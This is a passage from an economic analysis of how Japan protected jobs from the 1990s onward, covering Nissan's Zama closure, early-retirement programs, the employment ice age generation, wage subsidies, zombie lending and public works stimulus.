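Of the 4,000 people at Zama, the 1,500 who made machinery and parts or worked in development and distribution would stay in the area. The other 2,500 had to move. Their average age was 42, three years above the company average, because many of those who could move easily had already gone to Kyushu when Nissan closed an older plant at Zama in 1992. Many of the 2,500 worked in final assembly, which Nissan had not yet fully automated.

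Management and union leaders had discussed the closure in secret before the announcement. The union then asked whether Zama could stay open, held meetings with its members and accepted the closure on two conditions. Nissan was not to dismiss anyone or ask for voluntary retirements, and nobody was to lose their job because they could not relocate. By April 20, supervisors had interviewed all 2,500 workers about their wishes and their families.

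In principle, workers would follow the cars they built as production of the Sunny moved to Kyushu and the Presea to Murayama, in western Tokyo. Dividing the workers in proportion to output meant that about 1,000 would have to go to Kyushu. Those who could not move would get jobs within commuting distance, at the Yokohama and Oppama factories, a development center in Atsugi or a parts center in Sagamihara.

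Nissan's loose job boundaries helped, as they had when it introduced robots. Car assembly workers could switch to engines or machining without much trouble. Experienced assemblers could not easily move into making industrial machinery, but some maintenance workers could. Managers also had to protect the promotion chances of 1,000 newcomers to the Kyushu plant without upsetting the order of promotion there.

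Families were harder to persuade. A personnel official told Yahata that wives and children were asking why they had to go to Kyushu "for the company's convenience." Nissan made videos about schools and housing there and planned to show couples around before they moved. The destinations given here are those planned two years before the line stopped, and the number who finally went to each may have been quite different.

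Zama's suppliers had no such guarantee. In *地域経済における成熟産業と知識創造型産業の育成への課題*, a study of the local economy, Kagawa and Yanagisawa report that 61 companies in the prefecture did business with the plant. A local bank expected 12 of them to get into serious financial trouble. The city had relied on Nissan for more than a tenth of its revenue. Kagawa and Yanagisawa still saw signs of recovery, because the stronger suppliers were finding other customers and Ford opened an inspection center on former Nissan land in 1996.

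Some of the people who moved faced another closure. In October 1999 Nissan, by then more than a third owned by Renault, announced that it would cut 16,500 jobs in Japan and close five sites, including Murayama. The Independent reported that some of Murayama's workers had come from Zama. A protest outside the plant drew 38 people, four of them Nissan employees, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Get used to it*.

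A firm can transfer surplus workers only while its other plants have room for them. Nissan is now also closing Oppama, which employs about 2,400 people and was one of the fallback destinations in 1993. It intends to move production to Kyushu, but The Japan News' *Nissan considers job placement help for Oppama plant employees* (2025) reports that the company was struggling to find places for everyone willing to relocate and was considering helping employees find jobs elsewhere.

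Smaller firms reached that limit much sooner. 畑's *1990年代半ばにおける自動車産業の雇用と処遇に関する補論* reproduces case reports from the car workers' union confederation. One parts maker with 720 union members closed two branch factories in 1994 and offered all 43 union members there a transfer. The new workplace was more than two hours by car from one of the factories, and many of the workers were women or had farms to look after. Four moved and 39 quit. At another parts maker, which closed entirely in 1995, 37 of 112 employees moved to the carmaker it supplied and 75 left. Like Nissan, both firms offered transfers, but for most of these workers the offer was little different from dismissal.

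### Paying people to leave

The same confederation surveyed its roughly 1,100 member unions on how their companies were reducing staff. The table shows how many unions reported each measure.

| Measure | 1993 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting overtime | 268 | 303 |
| Ending the contracts of part-timers and similar staff | 221 | 242 |
| Hiring fewer school and university leavers | 207 | 287 |
| Moving staff within the firm | 183 | 214 |
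| Secondment | 84 | 101 |
| Permanent transfer | 38 | 46 |
| Voluntary retirement | 7 | 24 |
| Dismissal | 0 | 0 |

Companies were still cutting labor in much the same order as after the 1973 oil crisis. Unions reported cuts to part-timers and to graduate hiring about 30 times as often as voluntary retirement in 1993, and at least ten times as often in 1994. The table does not show how many people each measure affected. Its zeros for dismissal do not rule out forced departures, because the survey counted only dismissals that followed the procedure in the Labor Standards Act and recorded any other forced departures as voluntary retirement.

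The count of voluntary retirements also leaves out many departures. No carmaker reported any voluntary retirements in 1994, yet some 850 people left one car company with about 26,000 employees in fiscal 1994, nearly three times the usual number. The company was offering extra money to anyone over 50 who left early. 畑 calculates that a 50-year-old with base pay of about 300,000 yen a month would receive 12 million yen on top of normal retirement pay of 6 million. Another car company, with about 40,000 employees, temporarily raised its bonus for leaving at 50 from 18 months' pay to 48. About 4,000 people accepted, according to press reports that 畑 cites.

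These sums far exceeded the three to five months of extra pay that the closing parts maker gave. In a 2019 interview, *雇用問題に対する産業別組合の役割*, Nakagawa and Wakisaka, two officials of the car workers' confederation, said that its rules required at least five months and that most recent programs paid ten or more. The confederation treats voluntary retirement as a last resort and rejects any dismissal of named individuals. Its rules also forbid companies from pressing weak performers to apply or preventing valued employees from applying. Nakagawa acknowledged that a company might lose the people it needed for its recovery, which gave managers a reason to avoid such programs or quietly break the rules.

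The large electronics companies had been shrinking for years before they became known for such programs. Between 1994 and 2000, the number of male employees fell by 24.8 percent at Hitachi, 22.8 percent at Toshiba, 19.5 percent at Fujitsu and 12.3 percent at NEC, according to Chuma. The companies relied mainly on the gradual methods that large firms had used in the 1970s, including moving employees to other firms, so some employees who left the parent company still worked within the same group.

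When worldwide demand for computers and telephones collapsed in 2001, these methods were too slow, because companies could no longer wait for people to reach retirement age. That August, Toshiba announced 18,800 job cuts, Fujitsu 16,400 and Hitachi 14,700, including jobs abroad. Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic products, had been a symbol of lifetime employment since its founder refused to dismiss workers in the depression around 1930. About 13,000 employees across its group took early retirement in 2001 and 2002. The companies still avoided selecting large numbers of individual employees in Japan for dismissal.

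Retention rates stayed high through all this partly because many programs were aimed at people over 50, while the rates for core employees cover people who were between 30 and 44 at the start of each decade. Kambayashi and Kato's tables show a drop at older ages. In 1997, 62.0 percent of male graduates aged 45 to 49 had been in their firm for at least five years. By 2002, when the same generation was 50 to 54, only 53.9 percent had. For men five years older, the share fell by just two percentage points between the same ages, from 1992 to 1997.

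The drop later disappeared, and retention among people in their early fifties rose over the full four decades. Kambayashi and Kato attribute the rise to the retirement age increasing from 55 to 60 and then toward 65. Even so, people who reached their fifties around 2000 fared worse than the generations before and after them.

### The employment ice age generation

The employment ice age generation consists of people who left school or university from about 1993 to 2005, when firms hired few regular staff. Chuma reports that vacancies per university graduate looking for work fell from 2.86 in 1991 to 0.99 in 2000. For high school leavers, the figure fell from 3.34 in 1993 to 1.30. The search was harder for women, with 0.45 vacancies per female graduate in 1996 compared with 1.33 per male graduate. Chuma says that separate figures for men and women stopped appearing after 1997, partly because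 the Ministry of Labor objected.

Graduating in a bad year matters more in Japan than in most countries because firms fill so many regular jobs straight from school or university. In *Transformation and Persistence in Japanese Youth Labor Market*, Fukui (2026) explains that companies sent vacancies to particular high schools, where teachers recommended one student to one company, largely on the basis of grades. This worked well while companies were hiring. When they stopped, students at those schools had few other ways to find a regular job, and employers looking for trainees the next spring usually chose from the next class.

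In *Long-Term Effects of a Recession at Labor Market Entry in Japan and the United States*, Genda, Kondo and Ohta (2010) compared men who had left school in years of high and low unemployment. Less-educated men in Japan who had entered the labor market in a bad year were still less likely to have regular work, and still earned less, more than a decade later, while the effects on less-educated men in the United States were temporary. The effects on better-educated men also lasted longer in Japan, but the difference between the countries was smaller. The economists thought that hiring through schools prolonged the loss.

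Critics of lifetime employment argue that protecting existing employees reduced the hiring of young people. Genda made this argument in *Who Really Loses Jobs in Japan?* (2003), which found that workplaces with many middle-aged and older employees hired fewer young people. Companies that would not dismiss older employees with outdated skills could still cut back on hiring.

Kambayashi and Kato agree that entrants had a harder start but argue that most of them later settled into long-term jobs. Of male graduates aged 20 to 24 who were new to their firm in 2002, 36.4 percent stayed for ten years, compared with 43.3 percent of the equivalent group in 1997. In 2007, when the 2002 entrants were 25 to 29, 58.0 percent of those with less than five years in their firm stayed for the next ten years, slightly more than the 56.2 percent for the 1997 entrants at the same age.

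Both groups entered the labor market during the ice age, so this comparison shows only that one unlucky group caught up with another. The next table is a better test because it includes men who had graduated before the crash. It uses Kambayashi and Kato's figures for the percentage of male graduates with at least five years in their firm.

| Group | Aged 30–34 | Aged 35–39 | Aged 40–44 | Aged 45–49 |
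|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 in 1997 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| 30–34 in 2002 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| 30–34 in 2007 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| 30–34 in 2012 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 65.4 | |
| 30–34 in 2017 | 55.7 | 60.2 | | |
| 30–34 in 2022 | 51.6 | | | |

Most of the men in the first row graduated during the boom, and most of those in the third row graduated in the employment ice age. The gap between them was more than 13 percentage points at ages 30 to 34, but it had closed by their early forties. Men without degrees also caught up by their late thirties.

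The catch-up took about ten years, and it was in how long people had been in their jobs, not in what the jobs paid. Under seniority pay, a man who joins a large firm at 32 is ten years behind a colleague of the same age who joined at 22, and he may never close the gap. Other men may have settled in smaller firms with lower pay, or be working on fixed-term contracts. So Genda and colleagues' finding of lasting losses is consistent with Kambayashi and Kato's finding that most men eventually found a stable job.

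The ice age does not explain the whole fall in early retention either. The lowest figure, about 30 percent, is for people who were new to their firms in 2012, and employers were short of labor for most of the following decade. Fukui reports that about 30 percent of new graduates leave within three years, mainly because of low income and poor working conditions. People who left early in 2000 had often taken a bad job for lack of a better one, while those who leave early today may be doing so because a better one is available. Fukui also found no sign that the growing number of older regular employees was reducing the share of young people in regular work, so the trade-off that Genda described may apply mainly when companies are shrinking.

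Government help came late for many who had not settled into steady jobs. The government started programs for jobless young people in 2000, and from 2010 it asked employers, through official guidelines, to let people apply for new graduates' jobs for at least three years after graduating. By then the oldest members of the ice age generation were in their late thirties or early forties. In 2020 the government raised the age limit at its support centers for jobless young people from 40 to 50.

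That year it also began a program to help people in their forties into regular jobs. Tochibayashi's *How Japan is rebuilding economic stability for its 'employment ice age generation'* puts the whole generation at 17 to 20 million people. It reports that over five years the number of non-regular workers who wanted a regular job fell by 110,000 and the number of regular employees rose by 310,000. Employers were looking hard for staff in those years, so some of these people would probably have found regular jobs without the program.

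### Non-regular work and slow wage growth

Non-regular workers rose from about 20 percent of employees in 1990 to 38 percent in 2019, according to the government's labor force surveys, and the share has since slipped to about 37 percent. Tochibayashi reports that their hourly pay in 2023 was about 70 percent of regular employees'. When Chuma visited factories in June 2000, agency and similar temporary staff made up 20 to 40 percent of production workers at several prominent manufacturers.

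Chuma also describes a troubled retail chain's closure of one store. Of about 20 section managers, half moved to other stores. The rest, including all the women, took extra severance pay, stayed in the city and found new jobs, apparently at 70 to 80 percent of their old salaries. The part-timers lost their jobs automatically under the company's rules. The company looked for work for them too but could not place them all. Its regular workforce fell by 35 percent in about six years, so regular employees had no guarantee of a job there either, but they were offered another post or a payment.

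The growth of non-regular work includes married women who would previously not have had a paid job, students, and people over 60 whom companies rehired on yearly contracts after retirement, so it does not measure how many regular employees companies replaced. In a 2017 book, Kambayashi argued that non-regular employment had grown mainly as self-employment and work in family businesses declined, while the share of working-age people in regular jobs had held fairly steady. For example, a woman who leaves unpaid work in her family's shop for a part-time job at a supermarket raises the non-regular share without displacing a regular employee.

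Women's job tenure also complicates the picture of insiders and outsiders. The share of women aged 30 to 34 without degrees who had been in their firm for at least five years rose from 14.5 percent in 1982 to 36.8 percent in 2022. Among female graduates of that age, it rose from 26.3 to 45.4 percent. Some of these women were long-serving part-timers, so stable employment did not always bring regular workers' pay. But it is hard to argue that women as a whole lost their place in the labor market so that men could keep theirs.

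Core employees paid for part of their own job security through their wages. According to the OECD, average real wages in Japan were only a few percent higher in 2020 than in 1991. Chuma found that the nominal pay rises unions won in yearly talks repeatedly hit record lows in the 1990s and followed the number of vacancies per job seeker almost exactly. Wakisaka said in the 2019 interview that car companies rarely cut monthly wages, because they can withhold the bonus instead. A company can also freeze the usual raise for each year of service.

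It is difficult to say how much of the wage stagnation came from workers accepting lower pay in exchange for job security, because other factors also held wages down. Productivity grew slowly, prices fell for much of the period, and the spread of part-time work lowered the average wage even when nobody's pay changed. The ice age generation has also gained least from the recent recovery in wages. Tochibayashi cites a labor ministry survey in which pay rose by 10 percent for workers aged 20 to 24, about 7 percent for those in their forties and 2.9 percent for those aged 50 to 54.

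### The Employment Adjustment Subsidy

The state reduced the cost of keeping surplus staff through the Employment Adjustment Subsidy, introduced in 1975. When a firm didn't have enough work for its employees, the government covered half of their pay at a large firm or two thirds at a small or medium-sized one. If a worker earned 10,000 yen a day, a large firm paid 5,000 yen for each idle day and a small firm about 3,300. Chuma gives the original limit as six months, with possible extensions of three months.

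In 1975 the subsidy covered 2.9 million workers and cost 55.2 billion yen, or 0.04 percent of national output. Chuma calculates that if all these workers had lost their jobs, unemployment would have been 5.4 percent instead of 2.0 percent. The 5.4 percent figure is an upper limit, because some of the money went to companies that expected orders to recover and would have kept many of their skilled workers anyway.

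Annual spending on the subsidy in the 1990s peaked at 65.7 billion yen in 1994. More than 90 percent of it went to manufacturers, and the steel industry received 80 percent of manufacturing's share in 1997. Chuma doubted that the subsidy was doing much to reduce unemployment by then. Steel was in long-term decline, and most of the young people without jobs had never had an employer who could claim the subsidy for them.

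The program grew much larger in the next two major recessions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government raised its share of leave allowances to as much as 90 percent for small firms that dismissed nobody, and spending reached about 650 billion yen in fiscal 2009. During the pandemic, the government covered the full allowance for such firms, up to 15,000 yen per person per day, and created a parallel scheme for part-timers without employment insurance. The two schemes cost more than 6 trillion yen from 2020 to 2022. The labor ministry's 2021 white paper estimated that they kept unemployment about 2.6 percentage points lower between April and October 2020. Like Chuma's calculation, this estimate depends heavily on how many of the workers would otherwise have been dismissed.

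In *The Role of Short-Time Work Schemes during the 2008–09 Recession*, Hijzen and Venn (2011) compared changes in employment across 16 countries that relied on short-time work subsidies to different degrees. The schemes saved the most jobs in Germany and Japan. Across all 16 countries, though, only workers with permanent contracts benefited, and the gap between them and temporary workers widened, so the subsidies strengthened the protection that regular workers already had.

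It also suits a temporary loss of orders better than a permanent one. If demand returns after nine months, the firm still has its trained staff, but if it doesn't, the government has paid people to wait for jobs that no longer exist, and they are older when they start looking for other work.

### Bank lending to failing firms

Banks also kept people in work by lending to companies that could not repay their debts. A bank that let such a company fail had to record the loss, and many Japanese banks in the 1990s had too little capital to do that and still meet international capital rules. They could avoid recording the loss by lending the company enough to pay its interest or by lowering its interest rate. Regulators mostly tolerated the practice because a wave of bankruptcies would have made banks fail and raised unemployment.

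In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) studied the consequences of banks propping up borrowers. Banks do not publish lists of these borrowers, so the economists looked for companies that paid suspiciously little interest. They calculated the least each company would pay if it borrowed at the rates banks charged their best customers. If a company owes 10 billion yen and the best customers pay 2 percent, it should pay at least 200 million yen a year. If it pays only 120 million, its bank is probably subsidizing it, and the economists would classify it as a zombie.

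By this measure, between 5 and 15 percent of listed companies in the industries studied were zombies before 1993. By the late 1990s and early 2000s the figure was roughly 30 percent, or about 15 percent when weighted by company size. The problem was worst in industries such as construction and real estate, and milder in manufacturing, which had to compete with foreign firms.

A zombie company keeps workers and customers that would otherwise go to its competitors. It also keeps prices low and wages higher than they would be if its staff were looking for work. Healthy companies then earn less, which discourages them from expanding and new companies from starting. Caballero and colleagues found that industries with more zombies created and eliminated fewer jobs and had lower productivity growth, and that the healthy companies in them invested less and added fewer employees. If they are right,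 saving jobs at failing companies left fewer jobs at healthy ones for other people, including graduates looking for their first job.

*Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* (Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini, 2020) disputes the original study's statistical method, which compares the performance of zombies with that of healthy companies. When an industry has a bad year, more of its companies become weak enough to count as zombies. These newly weak companies raise the zombie group's average performance, so the gap between zombies and healthy companies can shrink even if the zombies harm no one. The original study's estimate of the damage to healthy companies may therefore be too high. This criticism does not cast doubt on the subsidized lending itself, which is well documented.

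Interest payments can also be a misleading sign of a company's health. A very safe company may pay less than the supposed minimum because banks compete to lend to it, while a failing company that borrows more each year to pay normal interest looks healthy. Fukuda and Nakamura (2011) corrected for both problems in *Why Did 'Zombie' Firms Recover in Japan?* by adding information on profits and new borrowing. They found that most zombies recovered in the first half of the 2000s, helped by staff cuts, property sales, debt relief and a better economy. So some of the employees whose jobs the banks had preserved in the 1990s lost them a few years later.

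## Public works as a source of jobs, 1990 to 2008

Wage subsidies and lenient bank loans kept people in jobs they already had. The government also paid for new work by ordering roads, dams and ports from construction companies whose private customers were building less. Between fiscal 1990 and fiscal 1996, private construction investment fell from 55.7 to 49.2 trillion yen, while government construction investment rose from 25.7 to 34.6 trillion. Total construction investment therefore grew by 2.4 trillion yen, not the 1.4 trillion sometimes given.

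Demand for construction had collapsed, but no new machine had taken over the builders' work, so the same crews could do much the same work for a different customer.

Japan was spending heavily on construction long before the 1990s. Observing Japan (2008), a blog on Japanese politics, disputed the idea that the country became a "construction state" in that decade. It quoted Jacob Schlesinger's book *Shadow Shoguns*, which says that construction spending equaled about a fifth of national output from the early 1960s and provided nearly a tenth of all jobs by the 1980s. *The Construction State*, a book chapter, describes how national development plans, beginning in 1962, channeled the country's savings into building. According to Higgs, in *Pity the poor Japanese*, the government's fixed investment took 5.0 percent of output in 1965, compared with an OECD average of 3.5 percent. When the slump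 came, ministries and contractors already had a way to turn public money into construction jobs.

### What the stimulus packages contained

The government announced most of the extra spending in stimulus packages, which it financed through supplementary budgets partway through the year. *Public Investment as a Fiscal Stimulus* (Brückner and Tuladhar, 2010) lists 15 of these packages. The table adds up the paper's figures by period and leaves out separate tax reforms. Public investment here includes schools, science and disaster repairs as well as roads and dams.

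| Years | Packages | Announced total, trillion yen | Public investment, trillion yen | Investment as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 6 | 66.3 | 33.7 | 51% |
| 1998–2000 | 4 | 69.7 | 27.8 | 40% |
| 2001–2002 | 3 | 25.2 | 7.6 | 30% |
| 2008 | 2 | 38.4 | 4.1 | 11% |

Much of the rest was loans and credit guarantees for small businesses and home buyers. The government also set aside about 10 trillion yen to buy land, which employs hardly anyone because it only changes who owns the land.

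The announced totals exaggerate how much spending rose. Japanese commentators call the new money in a package *mamizu*, or "true water". Kuttner and Posen (2001), in *The Great Recession*, found that the packages of August 1992 and April 1993 were announced as 5 percent of national output but added only 2 percent. One reason, Brückner and Tuladhar explain, is that the government's initial budget each year was usually smaller than what it had spent the year before. If it spends 100 one year, budgets 94 for the next and then announces a package of 8, spending rises by only 2.

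Another reason was that many local governments were too deep in debt to pay their share of new projects, so some projects in the national budget never went ahead. Local governments carried out about 80 percent of public works in the 1990s and financed about 65 percent. The central government was to provide only half the money for the November 1999 package, for example, and Kuttner and Posen report that the full amount was never spent.

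### How many jobs depended on the spending

The finance ministry's Policy Research Institute estimated the share of jobs in each prefecture, the main unit of regional government, that existed because of public works. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. A road builder buys concrete, the concrete maker buys cement and electricity, and the employees of all three spend their wages in local shops. In the standard calculation, f is the list of government orders, x is the output that each industry must produce, and A is a table of what each industry buys from the others for every yen of its own output:

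x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If every industry spent 30 percent of its revenue on supplies from other Japanese firms, an order of 100 yen would lead to further orders of 30, 9, 2.7 and so on, for a total of about 143 yen including the original order. Multiplying each industry's output by the workers it needs per yen of output gives the number of jobs. The institute added the jobs that depend on workers' spending and allowed for purchases from other prefectures.

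The table shows its results as a percentage of all workers, including farmers and other self-employed people.

| Area | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8.9 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| Metropolitan areas | 6.7 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Rural areas | 11.3 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Tokyo | 5.7 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Hokkaido | 17.5 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Kochi | 14.2 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 22.2 |
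| Okinawa | 20.9 | 18.1 | 22.8 | 23.3 |

Japan had about 65 million workers in 1999, so the rise of 2.5 percentage points since 1990 amounts to about 1.6 million jobs. About 3.2 million people were unemployed that year, or 4.7 percent of the labor force. If everyone in those 1.6 million jobs had also been unemployed, the rate would have been about 7 percent.

That is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that nobody in a job tied to public works would have found another one. Some would have, perhaps at lower pay. Others would have retired or stopped looking, and official statistics would not have counted them as unemployed. The method also counts the jobs that government money supports without subtracting any lost elsewhere, for example because households expect higher taxes and save more. The result also depends on the starting year, since public works were at a low point in 1990,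 at the end of the boom. Measured from 1985, the increase is closer to 1.4 million jobs.

The regional pattern is more reliable than the total, because the same assumptions apply to every prefecture. Rural areas depended on public works more than cities did in 1990, and the gap then widened. In Kochi, on the island of Shikoku, the share of jobs that depended on public works rose by almost half in nine years. Most of the big manufacturers and banks in the previous sections employed their staff in or near the large cities, where public works mattered much less.

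### The rise and the withdrawal in Hokkaido

Hokkaido, the large northern island, was one region that relied on this spending. In the first half of the 1990s, while big cities were losing jobs, total employment in Hokkaido rose by 5.6 percent and construction employment by more than 8 percent. In the second half, total employment fell by 5.9 percent and construction employment by 14 percent. Hokkaido therefore ended the decade with slightly fewer jobs than at the start, and about 7 percent fewer in construction.

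Construction jobs alone cannot explain the rise in total employment. An 8 percent increase in construction jobs would raise total employment by 5.6 percent only if construction employed 70 percent of all workers. Suppliers and shops must have added jobs because of public works, and other industries may have grown for unrelated reasons. Construction's contribution is clearer in Yamagata, in the north of the main island, where employment rose by 17,000 in the early 1990s. About 10,000 of the new jobs were in construction, while manufacturing and wholesaling were already shrinking.

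Public works spending peaked in fiscal 1996, after which worries about government debt led to cuts. At first the government cut spending mainly in the cities, and spending per head in rural areas stayed flat. The stimulus packages of 1998, which followed a new recession, interrupted the decline. By fiscal 2002, government construction investment had fallen to 25.1 trillion yen, 27 percent below its 1996 level and slightly below its 1990 level.

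Koizumi Junichiro, who became prime minister in April 2001, made the decline in public works spending a policy. He told parliament that earlier attempts to spend the country out of stagnation had only left it with an enormous deficit. His government cut the public works budget by about a tenth in fiscal 2002 and by less in each following year. According to the land ministry's figures, government construction investment had fallen to about 17 trillion yen by fiscal 2008, half its 1996 level. The labor force survey counted 6.85 million people in construction in 1997 and 5.37 million in 2008.

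Unemployment in Japan rose from 3.4 percent in 1997 to 5.3 percent in 2003. The increase was only 0.9 points in Tokyo and much steeper in Hokkaido, the northeast and Kyushu, which is consistent with the loss of public works being a cause. It was also steep in the Kansai region around Osaka, where few jobs depended on public works, so other causes, such as factories moving abroad, must have contributed. In earlier upturns, jobs in the countryside had begun to increase about a year after those in Tokyo, but when the national economy recovered after 2002, they showed no clear improvement even after more than three years.

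### What an extra yen added to local output

The fiscal multiplier is the change in output for each extra yen of public spending. Calculating it from an input-output table means assuming most of the answer, because every government order is counted as additional business. Brückner and Tuladhar instead estimated the multiplier using data from Japan's 47 prefectures between 1990 and 2000. They tested whether output per head grew more in a prefecture when its public investment rose more than other prefectures' did.

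The economists removed permanent differences between prefectures and changes common to all of them, such as a cut in interest rates, as Adachi and colleagues did with industries. They also controlled for tax revenue, debt, private investment, employment and sales to other regions. Governments may spend more where the local economy is doing badly, which would make the spending look useless or harmful. To reduce this problem, they used earlier changes in public investment to predict its current level.

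A 1 percent rise in public investment increased a prefecture's output by 0.033 percent in the same year. Public investment was about 12 percent of output, so the multiplier is 0.033 ÷ 0.12, or 0.28, which means an extra 100 yen of public works raised local output by 28 yen. Part of each year's gain carries over into the next, so if the higher spending is permanent, the gain gradually rises to 67 yen.

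The effects differed greatly by type of project. Estimates marked "n.s." are again not statistically significant.

| Public investment | Rise in local output per extra 100 yen, same year |
|---|---|
| All projects | 28 yen |
| Farming, forestry and fisheries | 204 yen |
| Protection of forests, rivers and coasts | 115 yen (n.s.) |
| Local roads, schools, hospitals and sewers | 35 yen (n.s.) |
| Highways, ports and airports | 15 yen (n.s.) |
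| Projects carried out by cities, towns and villages | 78 yen |
| Projects carried out by the central government | 26 yen (n.s.) |
| Projects carried out by prefectures | 14 yen (n.s.) |

The figure for farming is based on only 12 percent of public investment, and small errors in a category that small become large when economists convert them into yen. The contrast between municipal and national projects is more useful. Brückner and Tuladhar suggest that municipalities spent the money sooner, used it to maintain existing infrastructure, and chose their projects better. The best-known projects, highways and airports, seem to have done the least for the local economy while they were being built.

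These multipliers probably understate the national effect. If a contractor in Kochi buys steel from Osaka, some of the benefit appears in Osaka's output. The method also removes anything that affected all prefectures at once, so it would miss the gain if the spending prevented a nationwide wave of bankruptcies. A different version of the calculation gave a same-year effect of 67 yen instead of 28, with a margin of error from 30 to 104. Brückner and Tuladhar also review estimates for Japan as a whole. Statistical estimates from past data are mostly 40 to 70 yen in the short run, although Kuttner and Posen's is about 200 yen over four years. Estimates from models of the whole economy are also higher, at 110 yen in one case and 160 in another.

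Brückner and Tuladhar looked for reasons why the multiplier they estimated was low. Private consumption fell by about 0.1 percent where public investment rose by 1 percent. Japan had also built so much already that additional public capital raised output by less than it had in the 1970s. The government spent more per head in poorer prefectures, but this does not seem to have been an important reason, since the multipliers there were not lower.

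Later regional studies are no more encouraging. Kondoh (2011) found that public spending had very little influence on regional economies after 1990. Miyazaki (2013), using more recent years, found that public investment had made regional ups and downs larger. The timing of the spending may help explain this. In prefectural figures for the 1990s, public works increased after the national economy weakened, but not after a bad year in the prefecture itself. If anything, a prefecture that had grown faster than the others got more public works the following year. The central government was steadying the national economy, so a region whose slump came at a different time received help when it needed it less.

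### Waste, too little stimulus, or a depression avoided

Critics point to Japan's weak growth despite the spending. Higgs, an American economist who opposes most government spending, calculated that the private part of Japan's output grew by only 1.5 percent during the 1990s, less than the population did. He also said that politicians rewarded their supporters with construction contracts. In *Learning from Japan*, written for the Heritage Foundation to argue against a similar program in the United States, Utt (2008) reports that Japanese government spending rose from 31.6 percent of output in 1991 to 38.3 percent in 2000, while income per head fell from 86 percent of the American level to 73.7 percent.

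Those figures show that Japan spent more and its economy did badly, but not that the spending was the cause. Government spending rises as a share of output whenever output stalls, and governments usually adopt a stimulus because of a slump. Japan's government claimed more than 65 trillion yen of stimulus between fiscal 1992 and 1996, half of it public works. Ishii and Wada (1998) argued more narrowly that they thought shortcomings in the public spending itself explained much of why the economy had not responded.

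In *Restoring Japan's Economic Growth* (1998), Posen argued that the government had done too little and that expansion "has yet to be seriously tried". His best evidence is the package of September 1995, which contained more new money than earlier ones. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Japanese fiscal policy in the 1990s* (2008), he noted that the economy grew by 3.6 percent in 1996, after 0.9 percent the year before. Growth in 1996 was at least 0.9 points higher than the main international forecasters had expected. Forecasters can be wrong for many reasons, and some households may have been buying early to avoid a consumption tax rise due in April 1997, but growth did pick up when spending did.

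In April 1997 the government raised the consumption tax from 3 to 5 percent, ended a temporary income tax cut and increased social security contributions. Kuttner and Posen calculate that the tax burden rose by nearly 2 percent of output, more than any earlier stimulus package had added. A recession followed within the year, but so did a financial crisis in the rest of Asia and the failure of several Japanese financial institutions, which makes it hard to say how much of the recession the tax increases caused.

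Posen's phrase is too strong when applied to construction alone. Government construction investment rose by 8.9 trillion yen in six years, almost 2 percent of national output, and whole prefectures came to depend on it. The phrase is a fairer description of the budget as a whole, in which tax increases and cuts elsewhere repeatedly offset the new spending.

In *U.S. Economy in Balance Sheet Recession*, testimony to the US Congress, Koo (2010) makes the largest claim for the policy, that the government had to borrow and spend until Japanese companies had finished repaying their debts, around 2005. Companies had borrowed heavily to buy property, and commercial land then lost 87 percent of its value. Even with interest rates near zero, they used their profits to pay off debt instead of investing, repaying as much as 6 percent of national output in some years. When households save and companies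 repay debt, the money stays in the banks unless someone else borrows and spends it. If nobody does, sales and incomes fall, and the process repeats.

Koo estimates that the government preserved 2,000 trillion yen of output over 15 years by taking on 460 trillion yen of debt. That implies a gain of more than 4 yen for every yen borrowed, at least twice the highest estimate above. The 2,000 trillion is the difference between actual output and output in Koo's own scenario, in which the economy shrinks to its 1985 size. He bases that scenario on the American depression of the 1930s and offers no model or test in his testimony to support it.

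Koo may still be right that ordinary multipliers miss something. Economists estimate them by comparing years in which spending was somewhat higher or lower, and those comparisons cannot show what would have happened if the government had let the whole economy contract. The two sides disagree mainly about that hypothetical. The evidence supports Koo's account of why private demand was weak better than it supports his total.

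Public works also account for less of the debt than either side tends to imply, and the government would still have ended the 1990s deep in debt without the extra construction. By 2001, national and local government debt had reached 128.5 percent of output, according to the construction magazine ENR. Brückner and Tuladhar attribute most of the growth in the deficit during the 1990s to falling tax revenue and the rising cost of social security. Each had added at least 3 percent of output to the deficit by 2000, compared with about 1 percent for land purchases and capital transfers.

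### Is "make-work" a fair name?

Higgs compared Japan's program to the "make-work" of the American New Deal, meaning work that exists mainly to keep people busy. Some of the projects fit that description. ENR described the three bridge routes between the main island and Shikoku, which cost $27 billion and included the world's longest suspension bridge. Traffic was about 70 percent of the forecast, and the tolls did not even cover the interest on the loans. Kansai airport, on an artificial island near Osaka, had lost money every year since it opened in 1994, and its owner was planning a second island for another $13 billion.

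The way Japan paid for dams encouraged waste. Tanaka Yasuo, who became governor of Nagano prefecture in 2000 and canceled two large dams, told ENR that the national treasury ultimately covered up to 80 percent of the cost of a dam. A prefecture had to pay for stronger river banks or dredging from its own taxes. Suppose a dam costs 10 billion yen and dredging would control the same floods for 3 billion. With an 80 percent subsidy, the prefecture pays 2 billion for the dam but 3 billion for the dredging, so it builds the dam, and the country spends an extra 7 billion. Tanaka added that more than 80 percent of the contracts for dams went to large firms from Tokyo, although local builders could have done the dredging or bank work.

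Rigged bids raised prices further. In 1996, a firm in Osaka bribed a city politician to learn the highest price the city would accept for a school gymnasium. It won the contract at $5.6 million and passed the whole job to a subcontractor for $5 million, so $600,000 of the price paid for no building work.

But the name does not fit the program as a whole. Almost half of public investment in the 1990s went to local roads, schools, hospitals, housing, water and sewers. The stimulus packages included 73 trillion yen of investment, of which about 13 trillion was for disaster relief, including repairs after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995. People needed these things regardless of unemployment. They also used the bridges to Shikoku, though less than planned.

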